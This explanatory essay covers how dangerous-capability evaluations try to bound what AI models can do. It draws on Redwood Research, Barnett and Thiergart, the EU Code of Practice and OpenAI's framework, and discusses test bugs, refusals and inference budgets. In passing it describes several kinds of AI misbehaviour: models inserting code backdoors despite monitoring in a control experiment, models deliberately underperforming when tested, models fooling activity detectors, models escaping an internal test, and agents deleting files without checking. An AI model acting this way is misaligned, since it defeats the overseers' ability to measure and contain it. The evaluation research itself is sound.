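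It also stops working once a model becomes able enough. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, after further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. For people who count obtainable ability, the uncertainty between the two announcements was already a reason to act, because OpenAI could no longer use its simplest argument for safety, that the model lacked the ability.

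### Evaluation as an upper bound

To support an inability argument, a test has to set an upper limit on what could go wrong. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* builds this into the definition of a capability evaluation. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, defines it as a procedure that yields an upper bound on how badly particular models could do on a measure of risk in a particular deployment. The procedure usually has four steps:

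1. Choose a risk metric, a number that represents the harm in question.
2. Construct a proxy task, which resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it.
3. Elicit the model's best performance on the proxy task.
4. Extrapolate from that performance to a bound on the risk metric.

Redwood's example is an experiment on models that write code for a company. The risk metric was proportional to the number of backdoors (hidden ways into the software) that a model would insert during its deployment. As a proxy, the researchers gave models programming problems and had them try to insert backdoors despite monitoring. A red team wrote prompts that directed the models to carry out the most promising attacks. The researchers then used statistics and game theory to make a cautious estimate of the risk in a real deployment.

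The delivery company's model can show how the numbers work. Suppose its developer wants to sell direct access to the model, and takes the yearly number of successful break-ins as its risk metric. The 100 practice programs are the proxy task, and elicitation yields 40 successes. If attackers make 50 attempts a year, then

expected break-ins ≤ 50 × 0.40 = 20.

This bound holds only if real targets are no easier than the practice programs, attackers are no better at using the model than the engineers were, and there are no more than 50 attempts. An evaluator can make the first two conditions more likely to hold by choosing easy practice programs and skilled engineers, but both choices raise the bound. The bound of 20 may therefore be far above the number of break-ins that would actually happen, so someone who reads it as a forecast may overestimate how dangerous the model is.

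Even a score of zero leaves some risk. A model with a true success rate of 3 per cent would still fail 100 independent tasks in a row almost 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). After 100 such failures, an evaluator can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 3 per cent, but a rate just under that would still produce an average of about 1.5 break-ins in 50 attempts.

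These statistics apply only to tasks like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60 per cent of a set of security questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real attackers don't draw their tasks from it and may find an approach that the test didn't allow. Extrapolation is therefore probably the weakest of the four steps, and running more practice tasks does little to strengthen it.

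### What people could do with a model, and what its inputs could bring out

Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of elicitation, which have different purposes but often use the same techniques. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what people could achieve by working on a model, for instance by adding scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on the dangerous behaviour that inputs in deployment might bring out, even if no user is trying to cause it.

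Suppose the delivery company gives its assistant a tool for changing customer records. A thief might spend a week finding a prompt that makes the assistant redirect parcels to his address. Human-bounding elicitation estimates how far such a person could get. But an ordinary customer might send a complaint with a combination of dates and addresses unlike anything in the tests, and the assistant might respond by deleting a thousand records. Limiting the thief's skill would not limit this kind of failure.

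In both cases the evaluator replaces someone or something she cannot test with a stand-in at least as dangerous, which Redwood calls a bounding adversary. A red team can stand in for malicious users. For the model's own behaviour, the developer can build a version that behaves as badly as the deployed one plausibly might, and measure the harm it does.

For the first purpose, the main question is whether the red team is more capable than the people it represents. Redwood imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The team is probably both larger than all such terrorists combined and more skilled. Evaluators can use evidence about labour and skills to discuss this comparison. The second purpose is harder, because nobody has a list of the inputs the model will receive in deployment, and evaluators have to argue that the stand-in is bad enough.

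A developer can therefore succeed at one and fail at the other. If the delivery company only lets customers choose from its menu, hardly anyone can manipulate the assistant, but it may still respond badly to a rare combination of menu choices. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, the larger worry is what people could do with the model, since they can retrain it in private.

### Testing again as conditions change

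An upper bound on a model's ability applies to the conditions under which the evaluator derived it. Redwood Research notes that a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for the whole machine learning research community, which keeps inventing better ways to use models. It proposes forecasting these improvements and monitoring them. In practice, the developer treats a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones, testing the model under conditions somewhat more dangerous than the present ones and repeating the test as scaffolding and training methods advance.

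How often it must do so depends on the safety margin, the distance it keeps between the measured score and the score it considers dangerous. If better methods add g points a month, tests take place every T months and the developer needs r months to respond, the margin has to be at least

g × (T + r).

Suppose the danger level for the delivery company's model is 60 of the 100 tasks, and new methods add 2 points a month. With a test every six months and one month to respond, the margin must be 14 points, so the measured score of 40 is acceptable. With a yearly test, the margin rises to 26 points, and the same score is too high. Steady growth is an optimistic assumption, though, because one new piece of scaffolding can raise a score suddenly.

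Redwood's proposal depends on the model staying secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can notice a dangerous improvement and respond. After an open-weights release, repeated tests can still warn the public, but nobody can recall the copies. The margin would therefore have to cover every improvement that anyone might make later, and no testing schedule could reduce it.

### Whether tests can set an upper bound at all

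Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what an AI system can do. Success on a task proves that the system can do at least that much, but failure proves little, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they used the best possible elicitation. More training, better scaffolding or a new way of interacting with the model might turn the failure into a success. A model that is weak at each part of a dangerous task may also learn the missing parts from material in its prompt. OpenAI accepts much of this, and its framework treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

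Barnett and Thiergart disagree with Redwood less than it first appears. Redwood's bound covers particular models in a particular deployment, facing adversaries of a certain skill, whereas Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluators can bound everything a system might ever be able to do. They accept that, for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what humans can elicit. A bound on misuse is therefore possible in principle, if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities.

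They doubted that evaluators met this condition in 2024, and thought it extremely likely that evaluations then missed important routes to harm or failed to bring out abilities the models had. As evidence of missed abilities, they cited a handful of tests on which later teams got much better results from the same models. This is good evidence that testers can miss abilities, but it does not show how often they do.

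Evaluators can gain an advantage over attackers by using things attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it. That advantage disappears if attackers obtain the model's parameters. Barnett and Thiergart therefore treat protection against theft as part of the argument for safety, since theft would make the evaluators' conclusion unreliable.

They are more pessimistic about systems that act on their own. Such a system might use its abilities better than any human tester did, so it would not be enough for evaluators to beat human attackers at elicitation. Evaluators also cannot test for a danger they haven't thought of. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that human experts miss. These objections apply mainly to generalization-bounding elicitation and largely do not affect the comparison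 between red teams and criminals.

### The cap on effort

Critics can also object that any model becomes dangerous with unlimited effort. Given enough working exploits and computation, engineers could turn a model that writes nursery rhymes into one that breaks into banks' computers, because fine-tuning on that scale amounts to training a new model. If "obtainable" includes this, every model has every ability, and counting obtainable abilities cannot help anyone tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

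The usual reply is to cap the effort at what a stated adversary could manage. OpenAI's evaluations are meant to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract from the model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, has a similar cap. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on the most advanced models. Companies that sign the Code agree to at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in each risk scenario. The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines elicitation as work towards accurately measuring the abilities that "can likely be attained", which leaves out anything possible only with unlimited effort.

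Another entry in the glossary describes attackers comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to 1 million euros on one operation. They already have substantial equipment for cyberattacks but no access to their target. The Code uses this description for the thieves a company must protect its models from. It does not set the budget for elicitation, but a threat model for misuse could describe its attackers in the same detail.

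Suppose 50,000 euros of work raises the score of the delivery company's model to 40 tasks, and 5 million euros of further training would raise it to 80. For an adversary with 1 million euros, the relevant score is the best that 1 million can buy, which is at least 40 and probably less than 80. The evaluator can leave out the score of 80 without claiming that it is impossible.

A budget alone is not quite enough, because an adversary also has alternatives. Barnett and Thiergart observe that sophisticated attackers may find it easier to pursue their aims directly than to spend heavily on eliciting abilities from a model, at least while the model does not far exceed human ability or automate attacks on a large scale. Elicitation should therefore count when it satisfies two conditions:

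cost of elicitation ≤ the adversary's budget, and
cost of elicitation < cost of the same result by other means.

"Other means" includes retraining another model that is already free to download. This resolves the case of the model that writes nursery rhymes. Anyone who could afford to retrain it to hack could do the same, probably for less, with a better open model, so its release gives them nothing new. The second condition is a form of marginal risk, so it too needs a fixed baseline. OpenAI's baseline for its biological threshold is the tools available in 2021.

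The difficult part is choosing which adversary to assume. A developer that assumes an amateur will need far less elicitation than one that assumes an intelligence service, and it has a commercial interest in assuming the amateur. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators may be unable to match a state's capabilities, and that the information needed to judge those capabilities is often classified.

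A person's budget is also a poor measure of the ability they can obtain when others share their work. If one well-funded group fine-tunes an open-weights model and publishes the result, somebody with 100 euros can use it the next day. For open weights, the relevant budget is therefore that of the richest group willing to publish. Redwood answers that a red team can read published methods too, and so keeps its lead over terrorists who act alone. That helps a developer that can still withdraw its model, but open weights can't be withdrawn, and the red team learns of the problem at the same time as everyone else.

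The cap also does not help with the second purpose of elicitation, because a behaviour can appear without anyone spending money to elicit it. For example, an ordinary complaint can lead the delivery company's assistant to delete records.

### What the rules require

The Code and OpenAI's framework both base their rules on obtainable ability, but they differ in how much they specify.

| | EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (July 2025) | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) |
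|---|---|---|
| Whose skill testers must match | The people who might misuse the model in each risk scenario; testers must also match the tools and scaffolding of its expected use | The adversary in OpenAI's threat model, at the high end of expected effort |
| What access testers get | The version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's internal workings; 20 business days is the suggested minimum for most tests | The most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses the test tasks, and the best available scaffolds; fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the parameters |
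| What margin the company adds | A margin suited to the risk, which must allow for incomplete elicitation and later improvements; no figure | An allowance for uncertainty, since one-time results are a lower bound; no figure |
| When the company repeats tests | Light tests at set points; a full assessment before release and after material changes; an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions | Before each covered release, after significant changes in deployment conditions, and as needed when elicitation methods improve; no fixed interval |

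The Code's requirement that tests match the model's expected use partly makes up for the limits of the budget cap. If a developer knows that customers will connect its model to a database, it must test the model with similar tools, whether or not anyone plans to misuse them. It must also consider how similar models are used, unless it can rule out those uses for its own. The tests therefore cover more than what determined criminals might do, but they still depend on foreseeing how people will use the model.

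Signatories must define their risk tiers by capabilities, and may add propensities or estimates of risk. A company therefore cannot place a model in a low tier just because it behaves well. The Code's duties fall on the company that provides the model, which may know little about how each customer uses it. This partly explains why the Code requires tiers to be based on capabilities.

Conduct and context still matter under the Code. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, monitor their models after release, and report how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk when testers have fully elicited the model's abilities. For the delivery company's model, this would mean comparing the harm possible through the website with the harm possible using the engineers' equipment, which would show how much the menu limits the harm. The Code also calls for enough engineering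 support to find bugs and refusals that might make a model appear less able than it is.

OpenAI combines the two views differently. It must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with a High level of ability, and during development too if the level is Critical. The company then judges how likely severe harm would be in the actual deployment, given those safeguards. It can reduce that likelihood by monitoring users or limiting access to people it trusts, without making the model less able. This partly answers the complaint that counting every obtainable ability leads to needless restrictions, because OpenAI can still release a model that scores high if the safeguards are good enough.

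But the framework gives OpenAI considerable freedom. Its leadership can accept or reject the recommendations of the internal safety group. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, it must announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind began with a similar idea. Barnett and Thiergart report that the first versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework explicitly discussed a safety buffer. Evaluators would look for weaker precursor abilities, and finding them would give the company time to prepare before the dangerous ones appeared. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous abilities may appear at the same time as the precursors, or soon enough afterward to arrive before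 the next test. Both companies have since revised their documents, but the objection applies to any policy that relies on such a warning.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared elicitation in practice for eight developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the Code's requirements. It recorded practices such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and "pass@5" scores in tests related to weapons of mass destruction. A pass@5 score usually counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. This scoring is appropriate for modelling an attacker who can try again, but it does not show whether the testers were as skilled as the people they stood in for, and the Code's cap depends on that comparison.

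### Tests before release and tests during training

Most of these rules focus on release. Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024 that this may be too late for a system that acts on its own, because it could cause harm during training or use inside the company. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models escaped an internal test, made the warning more concrete.

OpenAI has been changing its rules since. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, in a separate document relating its practices to the EU Code and Californian law. By 18 August it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and its new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the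 company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It wants this documentation to become a full safety case eventually, but acknowledges that it will be hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

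In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described safety reviews between three stages: research, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders. The company relies most on containment during research, when it knows least about a model's tendencies, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. It tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their restrictions, or contact agents they should be isolated from.

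These teams are bounding adversaries in Redwood's sense, but use models instead of a human red team. Their failure to escape supports a bound only for models that are no better at escaping. A model still in training may surpass them at this before the next test, so OpenAI needs a margin here as well.

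## Why models underperform without intending to

The right size for a safety margin depends partly on why tests miss abilities. Most of the known causes don't involve any intent by the model, and they differ mainly in who can remove them and how much work that takes. If a grading program rejects correct answers, the testers can fix it within days, but a model that has had little practice at long tasks may need more training.

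### Faults in the test

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. To test one, evaluators need software that starts a computer for the agent, passes on the instructions, runs the tools, enforces limits on time and memory, and compares the result with the right answer. A bug in any part of this software can give the agent a failing score on a task it is able to do.

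CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data, had several such bugs. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78 per cent on it in December 2025. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the test's developers, reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had noticed faults in the grading. The developers had run each task three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had zero width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an answer of 96.12 when the grader expected 96.124991. Some instructions were also ambiguous. The score rose to 95 per cent after the developers checked the rejected answers by hand, accepted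 eight of them, and removed one task that had become impossible.

The checks took three days. The bugs had attracted little notice while agents were weak, because the best score was only about 20 per cent when the developers built the test. A test of dangerous abilities could also have bugs that come to light only once a model is capable enough for a wrong score to matter. Anthropic's engineers advise that when a leading model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken.

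Limits on computing power can stop an agent early. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares the same model's results on a set of programming tasks under six different limits. The strictest limit shut a task down as soon as it exceeded its allotted memory, even for a moment, and 5.8 per cent of tasks ended in infrastructure errors. Without limits, 0.5 per cent did, and the model's score was 6 points higher. The reduction in crashes explains little of that gain. Tripling the allowance removed most crashes without measurably changing the score, since most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. The score rose only when agents had enough memory to try methods that needed it, such as installing large software packages.

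Faults can also raise a score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that the scaffold supplied with one test contained examples from that test, and removed it from the analysis.

Testers can usually fix a grading bug themselves. Until they do, the bug hides the model's ability only from them, because a thief can use a working exploit even if the grader rejects it.

### Prompts that do not reach what a model has learned

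A model may be able to do a task but perform badly because of how the task is set up. Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench with the test's standard scaffold, then 78 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. The test's developers were unsure why Claude Code helped so much. They suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work with it, or that detailed instructions written for weaker models were getting in the way of a stronger one. The older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points better with the standard scaffold than in Claude Code, so neither scaffold was best for both models.

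This obstacle was cheap to remove. Claude Code is a commercial product, and the leaderboard's page on *Claude Code* lists a cost of about 87 dollars for the whole 78 per cent run. Anyone using the model through Claude Code already had access to the ability that the standard scaffold had missed. A standard scaffold does not always hold a model back, though. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, compares METR's default scaffolds with Claude Code and with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Neither product enabled Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 to complete longer tasks than the default scaffolds did.

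A small experiment from 2024 shows how an ability can exist before ordinary prompts bring it out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, worked mainly at Harvard, with a co-author at the University of Michigan. They trained simple image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. The models received their instructions as numbers for colour and size. At intervals during training, the researchers tried three ways of asking:

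- They gave the instruction in its usual form.
- They exaggerated the colour, asking for a stronger blue than usual.
- They intervened inside the model, adding the component that represented "blue".

Both unusual methods produced small blue circles in all five runs from about 6,000 training steps onward. The usual instruction worked in only some runs, starting at about 8,000 steps.

Two results suggest that the interventions did not add the ability. First, no method worked before the transition, and both unusual methods began to work at about the same point. Second, when the researchers took the component that processes instructions from a fully trained model and put it into earlier copies, copies from about that point onward responded to the usual instruction. Later training therefore seems mainly to have connected the instruction to something the model could already draw. In a further experiment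 with photographs of celebrities, a model never learned to produce women with hats from ordinary instructions within 2 million training steps, but it produced them when the researchers intervened internally.

Park and colleagues present their result as a hypothesis about generative models in general, and acknowledge that it rests mainly on synthetic data with very simple concepts. The result does not show how often large language models have hidden abilities. Their image generators also normally took requests in essentially one form, whereas people can word a request to a language model in many ways, so they have many more chances to find an instruction that works.

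### Refusals

Developers train assistants to decline harmful requests, and tests of dangerous abilities consist largely of requests that look harmful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* measured the effect in 6,390 records from the institute's own tests, in which nine models attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times each. One model failed to engage with the task in at least 30 per cent of its attempts. It submitted apologies through the tool meant for answers, calling that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These attempts counted as failures in the pass rate, but the institute concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried.

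Refusals still affect newer tests. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks, the maintainers fixed 19 tasks and allowed eight hours for each. They report that the remaining errors are largely refusals and answers over the length limit, and they removed two tasks because of refusals.

The developer can get around refusals most easily by testing a version of the model trained to follow every request. Redwood Research warns that this version might still have some aversion to harm, but expects that developers could remove it by including a few dangerous tasks in the training. Outside evaluators may need the developer's permission to use that version. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, and people without them can try rewording the request.

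### Imitation of human writers

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, so a model may answer as a typical writer would even when it could do better. If someone asks who runs an anonymous social media account, most people would say they can't tell, and a model might say the same even if it recognised the owner's style. Redwood thinks future models may well be able to recognise people this way. In another of its examples, a model is told to fool a detector that reads its internal activity. The model might write what a person would say to such an odd request instead of working out how to fool the detector.

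The evidence that imitating people lowers models' performance is thin. Redwood offers reasoning and one observation, from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, which suggests that the best way for a model to work may differ from a person's, but does not show how large the effect on performance is. A user may be able to avoid the problem by specifying a method that people would not normally use, such as making 50 attempts and keeping the best. Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, which need not reward resemblance to human work, so imitation probably matters less than it once did, at least for tasks that a program can score.

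### Little practice at long, untidy tasks

Some of the models the UK institute tested started a task and then gave up. They declared it impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do next, although no user was there. This would be reasonable in a chat, where somebody can reply, and it looks like a habit carried over from training on conversations. The newest model from each of the two developers, the latest of them from May 2025, hardly ever did this, so developers seem able to remove the habit through training.

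Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found a larger gap between conversation and action. They collected 328 cases in which agents took a risky action with simulated tools, such as deleting files to free disk space without checking whether the files mattered. They made three tests from each case. In the first, a model read a short description of the situation and said whether the action was risky. In the second, it judged the full record of the agent's work. In the third, it took over the task just before the risky action and had to continue.

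| Test | Pass rates across models |
|---|---|
| Recognising the risk in a short description | above 98% |
| Recognising the risk in the full record | 60.3–88.4% |
| Continuing the task safely | 4.8–25.6% |

The agents here had an unused ability that would have made them safer. Tang and colleagues suspect that developers had done most of their safety training on conversations. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised the share of safe continuations from 9.1 to 53.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and from 4.9 to 16.5 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. When a second copy of the same model checked each proposed action, using a short summary of the situation, the shares were 72.3 and 45.4 per cent. A company that builds a product on the model can use both methods without retraining it, though the second copy adds to the running cost.

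The figures probably overstate the gap between recognising risks and acting safely. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed both recognition tests. An agent had already gone wrong in every case, which makes low rates of safe action less surprising, and a continuation passed only if another model gave it the highest safety score. The models tested date from 2023 to early 2025. The more capable ones showed no clear tendency to act more safely on the risks they recognised, but this is weak evidence about agents that developers have since trained on long tasks.

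### Spurious and real failures

When a model fails a task, an evaluator needs to know whether a little more work would have produced a success. To decide this, METR (2024) proposed calling a failure spurious if it has nothing to do with the model's underlying ability and a small fix would remove it on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, an ethical refusal, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. METR put "real" in quotation marks because better tools might still remove some of these failures.

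It described the cases in between as trade-offs. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to check less would cause mistakes elsewhere.

METR suggested several signs that a model's bad habit is spurious, including that an attentive non-expert can spot it and that it recurs in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are. Evaluators should work on all kinds of failure using practice tasks. On the final test, they should correct only the spurious failures, either by repairing the fault and then rerunning the task or continuing from that point, or by counting the attempt as a success.

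The choice between these corrections can change the result. Suppose that crashes caused 10 of the 60 failures by the delivery company's model. Counting every crash as a success would raise its score from 40 to 50. Rerunning the crashed tasks might add only 2 or 3 points if most of those attempts would have failed anyway, as Anthropic later found with its own crashes. The higher score may suit a cautious upper bound, but it is a poor estimate of what the model can do.

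METR described its categories as informed but untested guesses. In its *Autonomy evals guide*, METR warns that misclassified failures can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is, and that finding and correcting failures may take a lot of labour. A small, experienced team might do it within a month.

### How evaluators sort failures now

Evaluators still use the distinction, but they now rely more on reading transcripts systematically. These are step-by-step records of what an agent did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is a collaboration between researchers from Princeton, the UK institute and several testing organisations. It sorts problems by the conclusion each undermines: that a score reflects ability, that the ability will be useful in practice, or that the agent is safe to deploy. Missing tools, grading errors,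 refusals and deliberate underperformance can all make a score too low. In work the paper reviewed, tool errors accounted for half or more of failed tasks, and supplying missing tools often improved performance by over 10 per cent.

An evaluator can't call a failure spurious without first stating what the score is meant to measure. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a token limit that stops an agent early. If the test is supposed to measure general ability at cyberattacks, the limit makes the score wrong. But if it is supposed to measure one model with one scaffold and one budget, the score is right, though it may not predict what happens with a larger budget.

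Reading thousands of transcripts by hand is impractical, so evaluators use other models to search them. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, a free tool, looks for refusals, badly configured tests and signs that a model knows it is being tested. Such searches find patterns more easily than causes. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) classified more than 3,600 failures as problems with tools, goals or logic. In one common failure, an agent kept examining a database until it had used up its allowed steps, without ever running the query it needed. Knowing this doesn't establish whether a reminder in the prompt would fix the problem.

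Experiments can help identify why models underperform. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) split ten image and video tasks into smaller steps and gave 12 models the correct answers to the earlier steps. On tasks that mainly required reasoning, average accuracy rose from 41 to 72 per cent, so over half of the errors had come from earlier steps rather than from the reasoning itself. On tasks about space and time, 72 to 75 per cent of the errors remained, which suggests that the models' spatial and temporal abilities are weak.

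Part of the gain may come from seeing how to break the problem down, since even wrong answers to the earlier steps improved performance on the reasoning tasks in 10 of the 12 models. Success that depends on someone supplying the missing steps also doesn't show that a model can do the whole task, and an attacker would have to be able to supply those steps too.

### Why the cause matters

Models can also underperform deliberately, but when the cause is accidental, it usually affects everyone who uses the model, including evaluators. A user who wants more from the model will reword the request, try another scaffold or rent a larger computer, and an evaluator who does the same will get roughly the same results. Comparing the red team's skill with the attackers' is therefore informative.

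That comparison fails if a model withholds its ability only when it appears to be in a test. It might then perform badly for an expert red team but well for an amateur who makes no special effort. Better prompts and tools might not help the red team.

Accidental shortfalls are also easier to train away. Redwood Research points out that a model with a general aversion to harm will show it on many tasks, including those developers use for training. If a model held back on only a few important tests, training on other tasks might never correct it. Evaluators might notice that the model was strangely weak at those tasks and strong at similar ones, but only if they knew roughly how well it should do. Redwood says nobody knows this for some abilities, such as a model's ability to manipulate its own internal activity to fool a detector.

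Persistent failure doesn't prove that a model intends to fail. Even with safety guidelines, Llama 3.1 acted unsafely in most of Tang's cases, and we don't need to assume it was trying to. Redwood itself worries about ordinary technical obstacles. For example, fine-tuning may need more examples than the evaluators have.

Deliberate and unintended underperformance can look identical from the outside. One model in the UK institute's tests gave up on a task, writing that it had no access to the necessary files. The files might have been missing, or the model might have failed to find them, fallen back on a habit from chat, or chosen to stop. Its written reasoning might not reveal which happened because, as Hu and colleagues note, the steps a model writes down need not be the ones that produced its answer.

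An evaluator often does not need to know whether a model is underperforming on purpose. If its score rises after she removes the obstacles she suspects, she knows that the ability can be obtained and what it took to obtain it. The motive matters if the score stays low, because she can't conclude that the model lacks the ability until she has ruled out both deliberate withholding and any remaining accidental obstacle.

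## How large the gap is between shown and obtainable performance

Evaluators can measure how much ability a test missed by keeping the model the same and varying the effort. They take a baseline score, add a tool, a better prompt or a larger budget, and report the gain and the resources it took. Those resources matter because they determine who could obtain the gain. The delivery company's model scored 35 points higher than it did with plain questions, but only after weeks of engineering. If changing a setting produced the same gain, far more people could obtain it.

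The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has standardised how its teams run such experiments. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes a checklist that covers choosing an appropriate baseline, running a pilot study and preventing test material from leaking into what the model receives. Researchers also report the methods that failed. Otherwise, a team could try twenty prompts and exaggerate the gain by publishing only the luckiest one. AISI also uses the experiments to compare attackers, since some methods require expertise in the subject and others mainly require computing power.

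### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare gains across tests. Ten more points on a mathematics test may represent a larger or smaller improvement than ten more on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which developers would have had to increase the computation used in training to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

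1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
2. Measure its performance again with the enhancement, such as a tool or a new prompt.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to match the improved score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model scores 30 on a test without a calculator and 50 with one. If a model would need five times the training computation to score 50 without the calculator, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

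Davidson and colleagues used results from other papers instead of running their own experiments, and they could often give only a lower limit on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to a search engine and a calculator, outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on several tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training computation, so the gain was more than 20. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain above 5.

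| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Having the model work as an agent that can learn from its mistakes | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
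| Generating 100 solutions and choosing one with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure but thought the figures were informative as a group. A large gain can also be narrow. Training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on tests of following instructions but no gain on many other language tests. Extra computation in the original training tends to help more broadly, so a gain of 20 on one test does not make a model as useful as one trained with 20 times the computation.

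These figures describe the models of 2020 to 2023. Before release, developers now train models to use tools and reason at length, so much of the gain is already in the baseline. The old factors are therefore not valid multipliers for a 2026 model's score. The unit is also hard to apply to new models, because an evaluator needs comparable models trained with different amounts of computation, and developers rarely publish those amounts.

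Later studies have mostly reported gains in points or in the length of tasks. In March 2024, METR compared several versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in different scaffolds. One scaffold performed very poorly until METR changed how it handled long outputs and commands that ran too long. Academic studies often skip such work. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI abilities, uses the term "publication elicitation gap" for the resulting difference between what the literature reports and what models can do.

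### Larger budgets

The best recent measurements of this gap come from tests of larger inference budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests in which AISI and Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI, gave models from November 2025 and earlier much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and about 8 per cent of its tasks were solvable only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The older models also gained from larger budgets, but less than the newer ones did.

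Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens),

where b is the number of points that each doubling adds. AISI suggests that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points each. The next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens, so the gains become steadily more expensive.

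Attempts with AISI's largest budget are still cheap for an attacker. They cost about 10 dollars on average and never more than 60. At 10 dollars an attempt and a success rate of 30 per cent, one success costs about 33 dollars, a negligible sum for an adversary with 1 million euros. Evaluators pay more because they need many tasks and several attempts at each to estimate a success rate.

It was unclear whether larger budgets would help outside cybersecurity. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same scaffold, which replaced earlier parts of a model's record with a summary when the record grew too long, a method called compaction. The models made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999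 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, they learned whether each answer was correct.

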